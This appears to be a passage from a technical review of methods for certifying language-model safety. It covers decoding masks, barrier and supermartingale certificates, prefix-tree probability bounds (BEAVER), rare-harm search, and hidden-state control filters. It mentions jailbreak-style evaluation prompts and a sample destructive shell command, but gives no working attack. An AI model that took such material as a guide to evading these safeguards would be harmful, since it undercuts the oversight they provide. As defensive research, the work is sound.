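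The decoder can avoid a dead end by masking the token that leads into it. This can make the preceding prefix a dead end too, so the decoder has to repeat the step until no more tokens need masking. In Iturbide and colleagues' method, a decoder that gets stuck during generation permanently masks the last token it chose, steps back and samples again. The probability of getting stuck falls towards zero as the procedure runs. The procedure never removes a string that the original decoder could have completed, but it changes the probabilities. In the GPT-2 example, masking shifts the 43% to the numbers 0.1 to 0.5, the only ones the decoder could finish.

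Automata can enforce any property that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, such as a ban on listed words, a date format or a menu of permitted commands. Checking brackets nested to any depth also requires a stack. In principle, every property of texts up to a fixed length has an automaton, but nobody knows one of manageable size for a property like "contains no harmful advice". Masking one token does not ban a word, because many token sequences can spell the same word.

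A valid format also guarantees little about content. Iturbide and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a positive integer while an automaton restricted the output to numbers. The model had about a 22% probability of writing a number with a decimal point. A stricter automaton would fix this case, because "integer" is easy to define.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to external safeguards: anyone with a model's weights can run it without the safeguards. A mask certifies only the deployment that uses it, so developers who publish weights need to know what the model does without the mask.

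### Certificates for a random jump

Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Their certificate is a function $R$ that measures risk, so it is large where the safety function $B$ is negative. For decoding, where only the jump is random, $R$ must not rise during a pass, and it must satisfy

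$$
\begin{aligned}
& R(x) \ge 0 && \text{at every state},\\
& R(x) \ge 1 && \text{at every unsafe state},\\
& \mathbb{E}\,[R(x^{+}) \mid x] \le R(x) && \text{at every jump from a safe state}.
\end{aligned}
$$

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. The conditions imply that the probability that a run starting at $x_0$ ever becomes unsafe is at most $R(x_0)$.

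To see why, we can stop each run as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The average of $R$ over all runs then never rises above its starting value, $R(x_0)$. Since $R$ is at least 1 for every stopped run and at least 0 for every other run, the share of stopped runs cannot exceed $R(x_0)$.

A weaker version lets the expected value rise by up to $c$ at each jump:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(x^{+}) \mid x] \le R(x) + c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{unsafe within } N \text{ tokens}) \le R(x_0) + cN.$$

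The proof is the same, except that the average can now grow by $c$ per token.

Random choice also repairs some of the damage that greedy choice does to smooth arguments. Let $r_w$ be the risk just after token $w$. The expected risk after the jump is $\bar r = \sum_w p_w r_w$. Under plain sampling this is a smooth function of the normalized final hidden state $\hat h$, because the probabilities $p_w$ are. Its gradient is

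$$\nabla \bar r = \frac{1}{T} \sum_w p_w\,(r_w - \bar r)\,u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is again the column that produces the logit of $w$. A controller can follow this gradient to reduce the risk of a bad token, even when the correction is too small to change which token is most probable. The dead zone of greedy decoding is gone.

Each run still jumps, and computing the average risk exactly requires knowing the risk after every token in the vocabulary. Top-k and nucleus sampling make the average discontinuous again, because a token's probability drops abruptly to zero when it leaves the permitted group.

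### Sampling in the two-token example

Suppose the decoder in the two-token example samples at temperature 1, with a logit gap of $100\,(x(1) - 0.7)$ in favor of A. A pass that ends at 0.69 then leads to B with probability 73%, and a pass that ends at 0.71 leads to B with probability 27%. The probability of B changes by at most 25 per unit of $x(1)$, while under greedy choice its rate of change has no finite bound because the output switches from B to A at 0.7.

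A pass that starts from 2 ends at 0.7358, which gives a logit gap of 3.576. Token B then has the probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3.576}} \approx 2.7\%,$$

and picking it sends the state to −2, outside the safe set. The chance that this happens within $N$ tokens is $1 - (1-q)^N$, which is 24.1% for 10 tokens and 93.7% for 100. The run that a greedy decoder keeps safe forever almost certainly becomes unsafe within a few paragraphs of text.

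For a certificate, let $R$ equal 0 along the passes that start from 2 and equal 1 at the starting state −2. Each jump raises the expected value of $R$ from 0 to $q$, so $c = q$ and the bound for 10 tokens is 27.2%, close to the true probability of 24.1%. From 37 tokens on, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

The version without growth fails here because token B eventually appears with certainty, so no valid $R$ can be below 1 at the start. This version works if the text can end. Suppose the decoder also picks an end marker with a probability of 10% at each step, while B keeps its 2.7%. Then $R = q/(q + 0.1) \approx 0.214$ at the starting state 2 satisfies the conditions, and the probability of ever producing B is at most 21.4%, however long the run lasts. For a fixed limit of $N$ tokens, $R$ can also depend on the number of tokens left. Setting it to $1 - (1-q)^n$ with $n$ tokens left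 gives exactly 24.1% for 10 tokens.

Temperature has a much stronger effect than length:

| Temperature | Chance of B per token | Within 10 tokens | Within 100 tokens | Linear bound for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 24.1% | 93.7% | None below 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.078% | 0.78% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.00006% | 0.0006% | 0.006% | 0.006% |

Halving the temperature roughly squares the chance of B per token.

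### Escape from loops and faults in long texts

The same exponential describes how a sampler escapes from a repetition loop. As long as the model keeps repeating itself, the context at each step is fixed, and so are the logits. Farid proves that at low temperature the probability of leaving the loop during one cycle is approximately

$$m\, e^{-\Delta/T},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest logit gap between a loop token and a competitor, and $m$ is the number of places in the cycle where that gap occurs. This has the form of the Arrhenius law, which describes how often a particle escapes from an energy well at a given temperature. The run AAAA in the two-token example is such a loop, with $\Delta = 3.576$, except that there the escape is the unsafe event.

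Farid tested the law on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. In each model, greedy decoding ended in a loop for 37 of 40 prompts. Gaps estimated from how the escape probability changed with temperature differed from the directly measured gaps by a median of 6.9% in GPT-2 and 5.7% in Pythia. This agreement is expected because the law follows almost directly from the softmax formula. The growth of the gap is more informative. In GPT-2, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts.

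Whether a sampler can stay in a loop forever depends on how this growth continues. The probability of never leaving is the product of the probabilities of staying in each cycle, which is positive only if the escape probabilities have a finite sum. Linear growth of the gap would make the sum finite. In most of Farid's loops, however, a curve that levels off fitted the gap best, with a median final level of 4.2 in GPT-2. If the gap does level off, escape is eventually certain, although the expected wait grows exponentially as the temperature falls. In GPT-2, the median temperature at which half of the runs stay in the loop fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles.

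The same calculation applies to staying in a safe set. Text of unlimited length can stay safe with positive probability only if the risk per token shrinks fast enough that the sum of the risks is finite. Any constant positive risk per token eventually leads to a violation.

Pakniyat states this for the factual claims in a generated text. His assumption is that, whenever all claims so far have been correct, the next one is wrong with a probability of at least $\alpha$, whatever the text says. It follows that

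$$\Pr(\text{the first } M \text{ claims are all correct}) \le (1-\alpha)^M.$$

With $\alpha = 0.027$ and $M = 100$, the bound is about 6%, which matches the two-token example. Pakniyat does not estimate $\alpha$ for any model. The bound covers only the whole history of claims, not the final answer, which can still be right if the model corrects an early mistake.

The inequality also can't serve as a safety certificate, because it gives an upper bound on the model's reliability and a certificate needs a lower bound. A lower bound requires the opposite assumption, that the risk per claim is at most some $\beta$. The probability of a faultless history is then at least $(1-\beta)^M$, or about 90% for $\beta = 0.0001$ and $M = 1{,}000$ claims. Proving that such a $\beta$ holds in every context the model can reach is as hard as finding the function $R$.

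### Searching the tree of prefixes

Wadhwa and colleagues add up probabilities over strings instead of searching for a certificate function. Their program, BEAVER, takes one prompt and an oracle, which is any deterministic test of whether a finished response satisfies the required property. BEAVER then computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response passes the test.

The program builds a tree whose root is the empty response. Expanding a prefix takes one forward pass, which gives the probability of every possible next token and thus of every prefix one token longer. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable prefix or response it has not yet processed. If this is a finished response, the oracle checks it. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that have passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

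These bounds hold after every step because the branches together always cover all possible responses. Unresolved branches count as failures in the lower bound and as passes in the upper bound.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up model that answers a request to show all files in a directory, including hidden ones. The oracle rejects any response that contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. After the first pass the probabilities are 0.60 for `ls`, 0.15 for `echo`, 0.12 for `rm`, 0.05 each for `chmod` and `cat`, and 0.03 for an empty response. The search stops when nothing more probable than 0.08 is left:

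| Forward passes | Prefix expanded | Responses judged next | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls` (0.18) pass | 0.48 to 1 |
| 4 | `echo` | | 0.48 to 1 |
| 5 | `rm` | | 0.48 to 1 |
| 6 | `echo ~` | | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `rm -rf` | `echo ~` (0.10) passes | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` | `rm -rf /home` (0.09) fails | 0.58 to 0.91 |

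The remaining 0.33 is spread over branches that are each too improbable to explore. Some of them don't need exploring, because a response that begins with `rm` or `chmod` can't become acceptable later. Rejecting such prefixes immediately avoids three of the eight passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER reaches a given tolerance in the fewest passes possible for any search that expands one prefix per pass. A prefix is at least as probable as any of its continuations, so every such search must expand all prefixes whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

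Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for three failures: leaking one of 3,294 listed email addresses, writing insecure C or C++ code, and producing toxic text. An automaton could prevent the first. For each failure they used 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions meant to break the model's safety training. Responses had at most 16 tokens for the email test and 32 for the others. They called a prompt risky if the upper bound on the probability of avoiding the failure was below 90%, safe if the lower bound was at least 90%, and open otherwise.

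For toxicity, BEAVER certified 281 prompts as risky for Google's Gemma-3-12B and left 18 undecided. A baseline that samples whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones certified only 52, despite using more computation. Over all five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on code. On the short email responses, both methods gave the same classification for nearly all prompts, but the baseline used 13 times as many passes.

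Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code and toxicity on modern hardware, with 32 prompts running at once. For code written by Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap between the bounds from 0.39 to 0.15, but raised the number of passes per prompt from 219 to 6,126. At the lower tolerance, 99 of the 300 prompts were still unresolved.

The decoding rule has a large effect on the difficulty, as further runs on the same model and task show:

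| Decoding rule | Risky | Safe | Open | Passes per prompt | Distance between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, $T = 1$ | 103 | 53 | 144 | 1,134 | 0.248 |
| Sampling, $T = 0.5$ | 98 | 148 | 54 | 531 | 0.042 |
| $T = 0.7$, nucleus 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 | 189 | 9 | 305 | 0.011 |
| Greedy | 85 | 215 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

Greedy decoding produces a single response, so the search follows only one path. The other settings concentrate probability on fewer strings. The 18 fewer risky prompts under greedy decoding suggest that a certificate for one decoding rule does not apply to another.

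The bounds are only as reliable as the oracle. In the shell example, the oracle accepts `echo ~`, which lists no files. The toxicity test counts a response as toxic if a classifier gives it or any of its prefixes a score of at least 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues varied this threshold in an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, and the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 at 0.4 to 201 at 0.8.

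The bounds that the paper describes as deterministic are deterministic only for fixed probabilities. The serving software returned slightly different probabilities from run to run, and repeating the same experiment changed between 3 and 6 of the 300 classifications. A strict certificate would need a margin for this numerical error.

### Lower bounds on rare harm

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree, but to detect harmful responses that are too rare for sampling to find. Their oracle judges unfinished text, and they assume that a harmful prefix stays harmful whatever follows. When the search finds a harmful prefix, it adds its probability to a running total. The total is always a valid lower bound on the probability of harm, because any harmful responses not yet found can only increase it.

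Hidden states guide this search. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, average the hidden states of each group and take the difference as a "harmful" direction. The search prioritizes prefixes that are probable and whose hidden states point in this direction across the layers. The bound uses only the probabilities of strings that the oracle has rejected, so a bad direction slows the search but cannot make the bound wrong, and the method needs no proof about the hidden states.

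In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, and an oracle checked its responses for three chemical names. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to 5.2% at temperature 1. The guided search, which kept the ten most probable tokens at each step, proved a lower bound of about 0.00004%. At temperature 0.2, the bound was about $4 \times 10^{-19}$. Each experiment, including all temperatures and settings, took roughly an hour on one processor.

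Under plain sampling, softmax gives every harmful string a positive probability, so a positive lower bound alone adds no information. Its size matters, and a bound of $10^{-19}$ has no practical meaning for a single prompt. The harmful responses that the search finds may be more useful than the bound, since developers can train the model against them. In one case, the search found a rare token that was consistently among the ten most probable and led to harmful answers whenever the model picked it.

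A lower bound on harm can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, using two models. With about the same budget, the search method certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma on toxicity, while BEAVER certified 47. For Qwen3-4B on code, the counts were 12 and 19. However, Wadhwa and colleagues also developed BEAVER, and they tested violations that make up more than 10% of responses, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer ones.

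### Whether certification still needs hidden states

BEAVER does not use hidden states. If nobody edits the activations, the string determines the next token's probabilities, so certification arguably doesn't need the continuous part of the model. A search over strings needs no differential equation, Lipschitz constant or token cell. It uses the network's actual layers, and it works even though the token choice is discontinuous. This approach worked well in the email test, where BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 passes per prompt and the average gap between its bounds was at most 0.043 for every model.

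The main objection is that the number of strings grows exponentially with length. Suppose a model generates 32 tokens, each chosen from two equally probable options. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER expands all prefixes of up to 9 tokens, which takes 1,023 passes. If the oracle can judge only finished responses, the bounds are still 0 and 1, because each finished response has a probability of only $2^{-32}$. Resolving every response would take about 4.3 billion passes.

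Length alone does not make the search hard. In the two-token example, each B immediately counts as a failure, so the search only has to follow the string of As. With a 10-token limit, it gives exactly 24.1% after 10 passes. For a fixed tolerance $\epsilon$ and a limit of $L$ tokens, the number of passes stays below $L/\epsilon$, because fewer than $1/\epsilon$ prefixes of any given length can have probability above $\epsilon$. The number of passes grows exponentially when the model spreads its probability over many phrasings and the user still wants narrow bounds.

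This can affect safe answers more than dangerous ones. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They sampled the chains instead of searching them, and computed bounds only for the answer that follows each chain. In the toxicity test, 301 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking led to a decision to refuse the request. BEAVER could certify the answer as safe for only one, because the model can word a refusal in many ways and each wording's probability falls below the tolerance.

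The search must also be repeated for every new prompt. To generalize across prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treated their 300 prompts per task as a random sample from a larger collection. They found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in the email collection are risky for each model. The paper's introduction applies this figure to all three tasks, but its detailed results give only 27% for code and 14% for toxicity in the least affected models. These percentages describe typical prompts from the collection and give no guarantee against an attacker who looks for the worst one.

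*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses the continuous embedding space to certify a model against attacks on the prompt. Randomized smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results. The combined result changes only gradually with the input, as does the expected risk after a jump. This method keeps random subsets of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. The certificate covers any attack that adds a suffix of a fixed length. Earlier certificates depended only on how many tokens an attacker changed, while this one also depends on how far the changes move the embeddings. The guarantee applies to the model run with the added randomness, not to the original model.

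Hidden states could also help with the branches that a string search leaves unresolved. BEAVER's lower bound counts every unresolved branch as a failure. If a function $R$ of the hidden state satisfied the supermartingale conditions, a prefix $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$ would add at least $\mu(s)\,(1 - R(s))$ to the lower bound without further search. In the shell example, the three unfinished prefixes `cat`, `ls -R` and `ls -la .` contain nothing forbidden so far and have a total probability of 0.17. A proof that each leads to a forbidden command at most 10% of the time would raise the lower bound from 0.58 to 0.73. But $R$ would have to cover everything the model might write after the prefix, so a bound that holds only within one forward pass would not be enough.

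## Guarantees proved for the continuous part of the model

Control theorists have proved safety bounds for a single forward pass by working directly with the hidden states. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, add one controlled vector to a transformer and give conditions under which that vector can keep a toxicity score below a threshold. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* extends their construction so that the score stays a fixed distance below the threshold. Both papers treat the pass as a differential equation, so their theorems address the flow condition of a barrier certificate. Neither gives the separate argument needed for the jump condition.

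### Steering the first row to protect the last

Let $y_1, \dots, y_k$ be the rows of the hidden state. Because normalization rescales each row, Silvestre and colleagues place the rows on an ellipsoid, the set of vectors with $y^\top W y = 1$ for a fixed positive-definite matrix $W$. Attention and feed-forward updates move rows 2 to $k$ along the ellipsoid. Row 1 belongs to an extra token before the prompt, and a controller sets its velocity $u$. This resembles prefix tuning, except that the added vector moves during the forward pass.

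A classifier $c$ assigns a toxicity score to the last row, the one that determines the next token. With a threshold $\gamma$, the safety function is

$$B = \gamma - c(y_k),$$

which measures the clearance between the score and the threshold.

The input $u$ reaches $B$ only after two steps. The clearance depends on the last row alone, and $u$ moves the first, so $B$ does not respond immediately. The rate of change of $B$ is

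$$\dot B = -\langle \nabla c(y_k),\ \dot y_k\rangle.$$

Through attention, the velocity $\dot y_k$ depends on where the first row is, but not on how fast it is moving, so $u$ is still absent. Differentiating again brings in the velocity of the first row:

$$\ddot B = (\text{terms without } u)\ -\ \langle \nabla c(y_k),\ \Psi u\rangle,$$

where $\Psi$ is the derivative of $\dot y_k$ with respect to $y_1$. Control engineers say that $B$ has relative degree two. A driver approaching a wall has the same delay, because the brake changes the car's acceleration and not its position. A safe distance from the wall is then not enough. The speed has to be low enough too.

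The barrier condition therefore covers both the clearance and its rate. In its simplest form it uses

$$B_1 = \dot B + \kappa B, \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

The inequality $B_1 \ge 0$ is Kong and colleagues' relaxed flow condition, which ensures that the clearance stays above zero. To keep $B_1$ nonnegative, the controller enforces $\dot B_1 \ge -\kappa_1 B_1$ for another constant $\kappa_1 > 0$. This inequality is linear in the input $u$ and has the form $p + \langle g, u\rangle \ge -\kappa_1 B_1$, where $p$ collects the terms that do not depend on $u$ and $g$ is the coefficient of $u$.

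Many inputs may satisfy the inequality. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of a controller open and report no simulation. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin* chooses the input closest to some nominal input $u_0$ by solving a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p + \langle g, u\rangle \ge -\kappa_1 B_1.$$

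With a single constraint, the solution has a formula:

$$u = u_0 + \frac{\max(0,\ -\kappa_1 B_1 - p - \langle g, u_0\rangle)}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\; g.$$

If $u_0$ already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter adds the shortest correction that makes the input satisfy the constraint. This correction points in the direction $g$, and its length is the shortfall divided by $\lVert g\rVert$, so it grows without limit as the input's influence disappears and $\lVert g\rVert$ approaches zero.

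### Where the input loses its influence

For one attention head, Silvestre and colleagues compute the derivative of the attention update as

$$a_1\, U\left(I + (y_1 - \bar y)\, y_k^\top P\right),$$

and projecting it onto the ellipsoid gives $\Psi$. Here $a_1$ is the share of attention that the last row pays to the first, $\bar y$ is the attention-weighted average of all rows, $U$ contains the value weights, and $P$ combines the query and key weights. The factor $a_1$ makes long texts harder to control. If the last row spread its attention evenly over 1,000 rows, then, other things equal, the controller would need a correction 500 times as large as with two rows.

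Their theorem requires $\Psi$ to be surjective, meaning that for any desired change in the last row's velocity along the ellipsoid, some $u$ produces it. It also requires the gradient of $c$ to be nonzero near and beyond the edge of the safe set. They argue that surjectivity is typical because the determinant of the matrix above is an analytic function of the weights and is positive when $P = 0$ and $U = I$. The weights for which it is zero therefore have total volume zero, so for any one state, randomly drawn weights almost surely make $\Psi$ surjective.

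However, a deployed model has one set of weights and passes through many states, and the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin* notes this and says the designer should check the determinant throughout the region where the model operates.

A small constructed example shows that this check is not enough. Put two rows on a circle at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, give them equal attention, and set $P = 0$ and $U = I$. Let the score be $1 - \cos\theta_2$ with threshold 0.5, so that the last row is safe within 60 degrees of angle zero. Then

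$$\dot\theta_1 = u, \qquad \dot\theta_2 = \tfrac12 \sin(\theta_1 - \theta_2), \qquad \dot B = -\tfrac12 \sin\theta_2\, \sin(\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

In $\ddot B$ the coefficient of $u$ is $-\tfrac12 \sin\theta_2 \cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, which vanishes when the rows are 90 degrees apart. The determinant is still 1/4 in every state. It accounts for all directions in the plane, but the first row can move only along the circle. At 90 degrees this movement is directly toward or away from the last row, and normalization removes its effect.

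For any weights, there are states where the controller has no influence. If the other rows are fixed and the first row moves around the ellipsoid, $\dot B$ reaches a maximum at some position because the ellipsoid is closed and bounded. A small movement of the first row from that position leaves $\dot B$ unchanged to first order, so the controller has no influence there. If any position of the first row gives $B_1 \ge 0$, this one does too, so such states lie inside the region that the 2025 theorem is meant to protect. Wherever the gradient of $c$ is nonzero, $\Psi$ cannot be surjective at these positions, so the theorem's assumption fails somewhere in its own safe region, whatever the weights.

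This also limits what any controller can achieve. In the circle example, the first row can turn the last row by at most 0.5 radians per unit of depth, however large $u$ is. If a feed-forward network turns the last row toward the unsafe side at a steady 0.6 radians per unit of depth, the controller cannot stop the clearance from eventually falling below zero.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin* makes a weaker claim, to which this objection does not apply. Its guarantee holds only while the state stays in a region $\mathcal D$ where $\Psi$ is surjective and the gradient of $c$ is nonzero, and the theorem does not show that the state stays there.

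### A filter that keeps a margin

Silvestre and colleagues' condition allows the clearance to come arbitrarily close to zero. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin* sets a required margin $\varepsilon$ and a higher target $B_c$, and uses a Barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without bound as the clearance falls toward the margin. Its simulations use

$$\Lambda(B) = \ln\frac{B}{B - \varepsilon}.$$

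The filter requires the excess of $\Lambda$ over its target value to shrink exponentially:

$$\dot\Lambda \le -\beta\,\bigl(\Lambda(B) - \Lambda(B_c)\bigr), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

It cannot require $\Lambda$ to shrink toward zero, because that would take unlimited clearance and $B$ never exceeds $\gamma$. Since $\Lambda$ falls as $B$ rises, the requirement amounts to a minimum rate for the clearance:

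$$\dot B \ge \rho(B), \qquad \rho(B) = \beta\,\frac{B(B-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(\Lambda(B) - \Lambda(B_c)\bigr).$$

With the simulation's settings, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $B_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$, the formula gives these rates:

| Clearance $B$ | Required rate $\rho(B)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.044 |
| 0.15 | 0.104 |
| 0.20 | 0.115 |
| 0.25 | 0.079 |
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.283 |

The clearance must rise when it is below the target and may fall at a limited speed when it is above. The required rate of rise shrinks again close to the margin, because $\Lambda$ is so steep there that a small rise in clearance lowers $\Lambda$ a lot.

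The input still acts only on the second derivative, so the filter controls the surplus $\sigma = \dot B - \rho(B)$. The filter solves the same quadratic program with a new constraint, which in the simulation is $\dot\sigma \ge -\sigma$. A surplus that starts nonnegative stays nonnegative.

A pass is therefore admissible if it starts in $\mathcal D$ with

$$B(0) > \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \dot B(0) \ge \rho(B(0)).$$

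From such a start, the clearance rises whenever it is between the margin and the target, which gives the theorem's floor:

$$B(\tau) \ge \min\{B(0),\ B_c\} > \varepsilon \quad \text{for as long as the state stays in } \mathcal D.$$

For example, a pass that starts with a clearance of 0.45 can fall to 0.3 but no further. A pass that starts at 0.2 never falls below 0.2, but it is admissible only if its clearance is already rising at a rate of at least 0.115, so the filter cannot correct one that starts there with falling clearance.

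The margin also allows for an imperfect classifier. The filter requires second derivatives of $c$, which many real classifiers lack, so a smooth substitute must replace them. If the substitute differs from the original classifier by at most 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute leaves a margin of at least 0.07 on the original.

### Simulations with two tokens

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin* tests both filters on two rows that move on a circle, with one attention head and the score $1 - \cos\theta_2$. The nominal input is zero, so the first row stands still unless a filter moves it. The main experiment has 150 trials, all from admissible starting states. A further experiment adds an adversarial disturbance to the input, with 40 trials for each strength:

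| | Earlier filter | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials that cross the threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that breach the margin of 0.1 | Not reported | 1.3% |
| Root-mean-square control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossings with disturbance 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossings with disturbance 0.2 | 78% | 65% |

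The last row's median worst position corresponds to an angle of about 54.5 degrees under the earlier filter and 33 degrees under the new one. The unsafe region starts at 60 degrees. The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort.

The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, the earlier filter with its threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.4. In theory, that change also gives a margin of 0.1, though it does not push the clearance back up toward a target. Without this baseline, the simulation does not show how much of the improvement comes from the Barrier Lyapunov function and how much from requiring more clearance.

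The theorem allows no breaches, but they occurred in two of the 150 trials (1.3%). The theorem assumes that the correction changes continuously, whereas the simulation computes a correction at intervals and holds it until the next one. A held correction is least accurate near the margin, where the constraint changes very quickly. The paper calls this a plausible source of the breaches and leaves testing it with shorter intervals to future work.

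Loss of influence could also explain the high control effort. The paper's weights were selected with the determinant check, and for two rows on a circle, every position of the last row with a nonzero gradient has at least two positions of the first row where the input has no effect. A trajectory that comes near one of these positions needs a very large correction. The published figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

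### What the equations leave out

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin* lists discrete depth, finite precision, causal masking and sampling-based decoding as features of deployed models that it does not cover.

The filter can act only at discrete layers, which limits how often it can correct the activations. With one correction per layer, GPT-2-small would allow 12 per pass. According to the paper, the resulting error should shrink in proportion to the interval between corrections, but the paper does not derive the constant, so a designer cannot tell whether 12 corrections are enough. Rounding errors are also disturbances, and the paper's disturbance theorem covers only those that enter through the first row's input. It does not cover rounding errors in the last row, which affect $\dot B$ directly.

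Silvestre and colleagues say that their results also hold with a causal mask. The formula for the input's influence carries over, because the last row can attend to every row with or without the mask. But the controller moves the first row in response to the last one, so information passes from the last token back to the first. The first row's keys and values then differ from one pass to the next, and the cached states of all the rows that attended to it are out of date. The software could recompute every row for each new token, but this loses the benefit of the key-value cache. Or it could keep the old entries and steer the first row only for the newest token, but then the other rows would no longer follow the equations in the theorem.

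### The missing jump condition

Silvestre and colleagues list among their contributions a proof that controlling the first token keeps the generated tokens in the safe set, but their theorem covers only one pass that starts in that set. For a longer text, every new pass must also start there. The most serious omission is sampling-based decoding, although greedy decoding has the same problem.

The score itself changes at each jump. Silvestre and colleagues' classifier takes the whole string and the last row, and scores the text that results from appending the predicted token. The clearance is therefore a different function $B_s$ for each string $s$. For the Barrier Lyapunov filter, let $h$ be a final hidden state that respects the floor, so that $B_s(h) \ge \min\{B_s(0), B_c\}$. The jump condition is then that for every token $w \in W(h)$ that the decoder may pick, the next pass starts in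 its region $\mathcal D$ with

$$B_{s \circ w}(0) > \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \dot B_{s \circ w}(0) \ge \rho\bigl(B_{s \circ w}(0)\bigr).$$

The floor applies to the last row at the end of one pass, while the new inequalities apply to the embedding of $w$ at the start of the next pass and use a different score. Neither paper makes an assumption that connects the two. In the two-token example, too, a safe final state can lead to an unsafe start to the next pass.

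A proof would first have to relate the score to the token choice. Silvestre and colleagues describe a score that depends on which token the last row predicts. Under greedy decoding, such a score is constant inside each token cell and jumps at the border, so its gradient is zero inside the cells and undefined at the border. Smoothing the score removes the jumps but leaves large, nearly flat areas where the filter has almost no influence. A logit gap between good and bad tokens would be a better choice for greedy decoding.

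For plain sampling, $c$ could be the probability that the next token makes the text toxic, which is smooth. The simulation's threshold of 0.5 and margin of 0.1 would then be far too permissive, because they would allow a 40% chance of toxicity at every token. To keep the total risk over 100 tokens at or below 1%, a union bound requires the probability at the end of each pass to be at most 0.0001.

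The starting conditions are easier to check than to guarantee. Computing $B$ and $\dot B$ at depth zero requires only the new embeddings, the classifier and the first layer's update, so a decoder could test each candidate token without a full forward pass and mask those that lead to an inadmissible start. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) also intervene at the predicted token, using their own barrier filter. As with the automaton masks, the decoder can reach a state where no token passes the test. The proof would have to show that every pass from an admissible start ends in a state where at least one token leads to another admissible start, and that the decoder picks only such tokens.

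Because the first token is artificial, the designer can start its row at any point on the ellipsoid in each pass. A good starting point could satisfy the condition on $\dot B$ for tokens that would otherwise fail it. The designer cannot use the point that maximizes $\dot B$, because the input has no influence there and the state would lie outside $\mathcal D$. The starting point also cannot change the initial value of $B$, because the clearance depends only on the embedding of the token that the decoder has just picked.

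Finally, the proof would have to show that each pass stays in $\mathcal D$ until it ends, and that the error of the continuous approximation is too small to move the final hidden state into a bad token's cell.

### The case for starting with an idealized pass

The main argument for this work is that some predictions about attention from continuous models have held up in real networks. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) review theorems showing that, under restrictive conditions, attention makes all rows converge to the same vector as depth grows, which they call consensus. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) reports that its simplified continuous equations produce clusters similar to those in trained transformers.

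Rodríguez Abella and colleagues tested two open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, under conditions beyond those of the theorems. They repeatedly fed the final rows back into the first layer and measured how far the rows' directions were from that of the first row. Averaged over 100 random prompts of 200 tokens, this distance fell to zero. It did so with and without feed-forward layers, which the theory leaves out, and even with random weights. After an English sentence had passed through GPT-2 XL four times, nearly every row decoded to the word "The".

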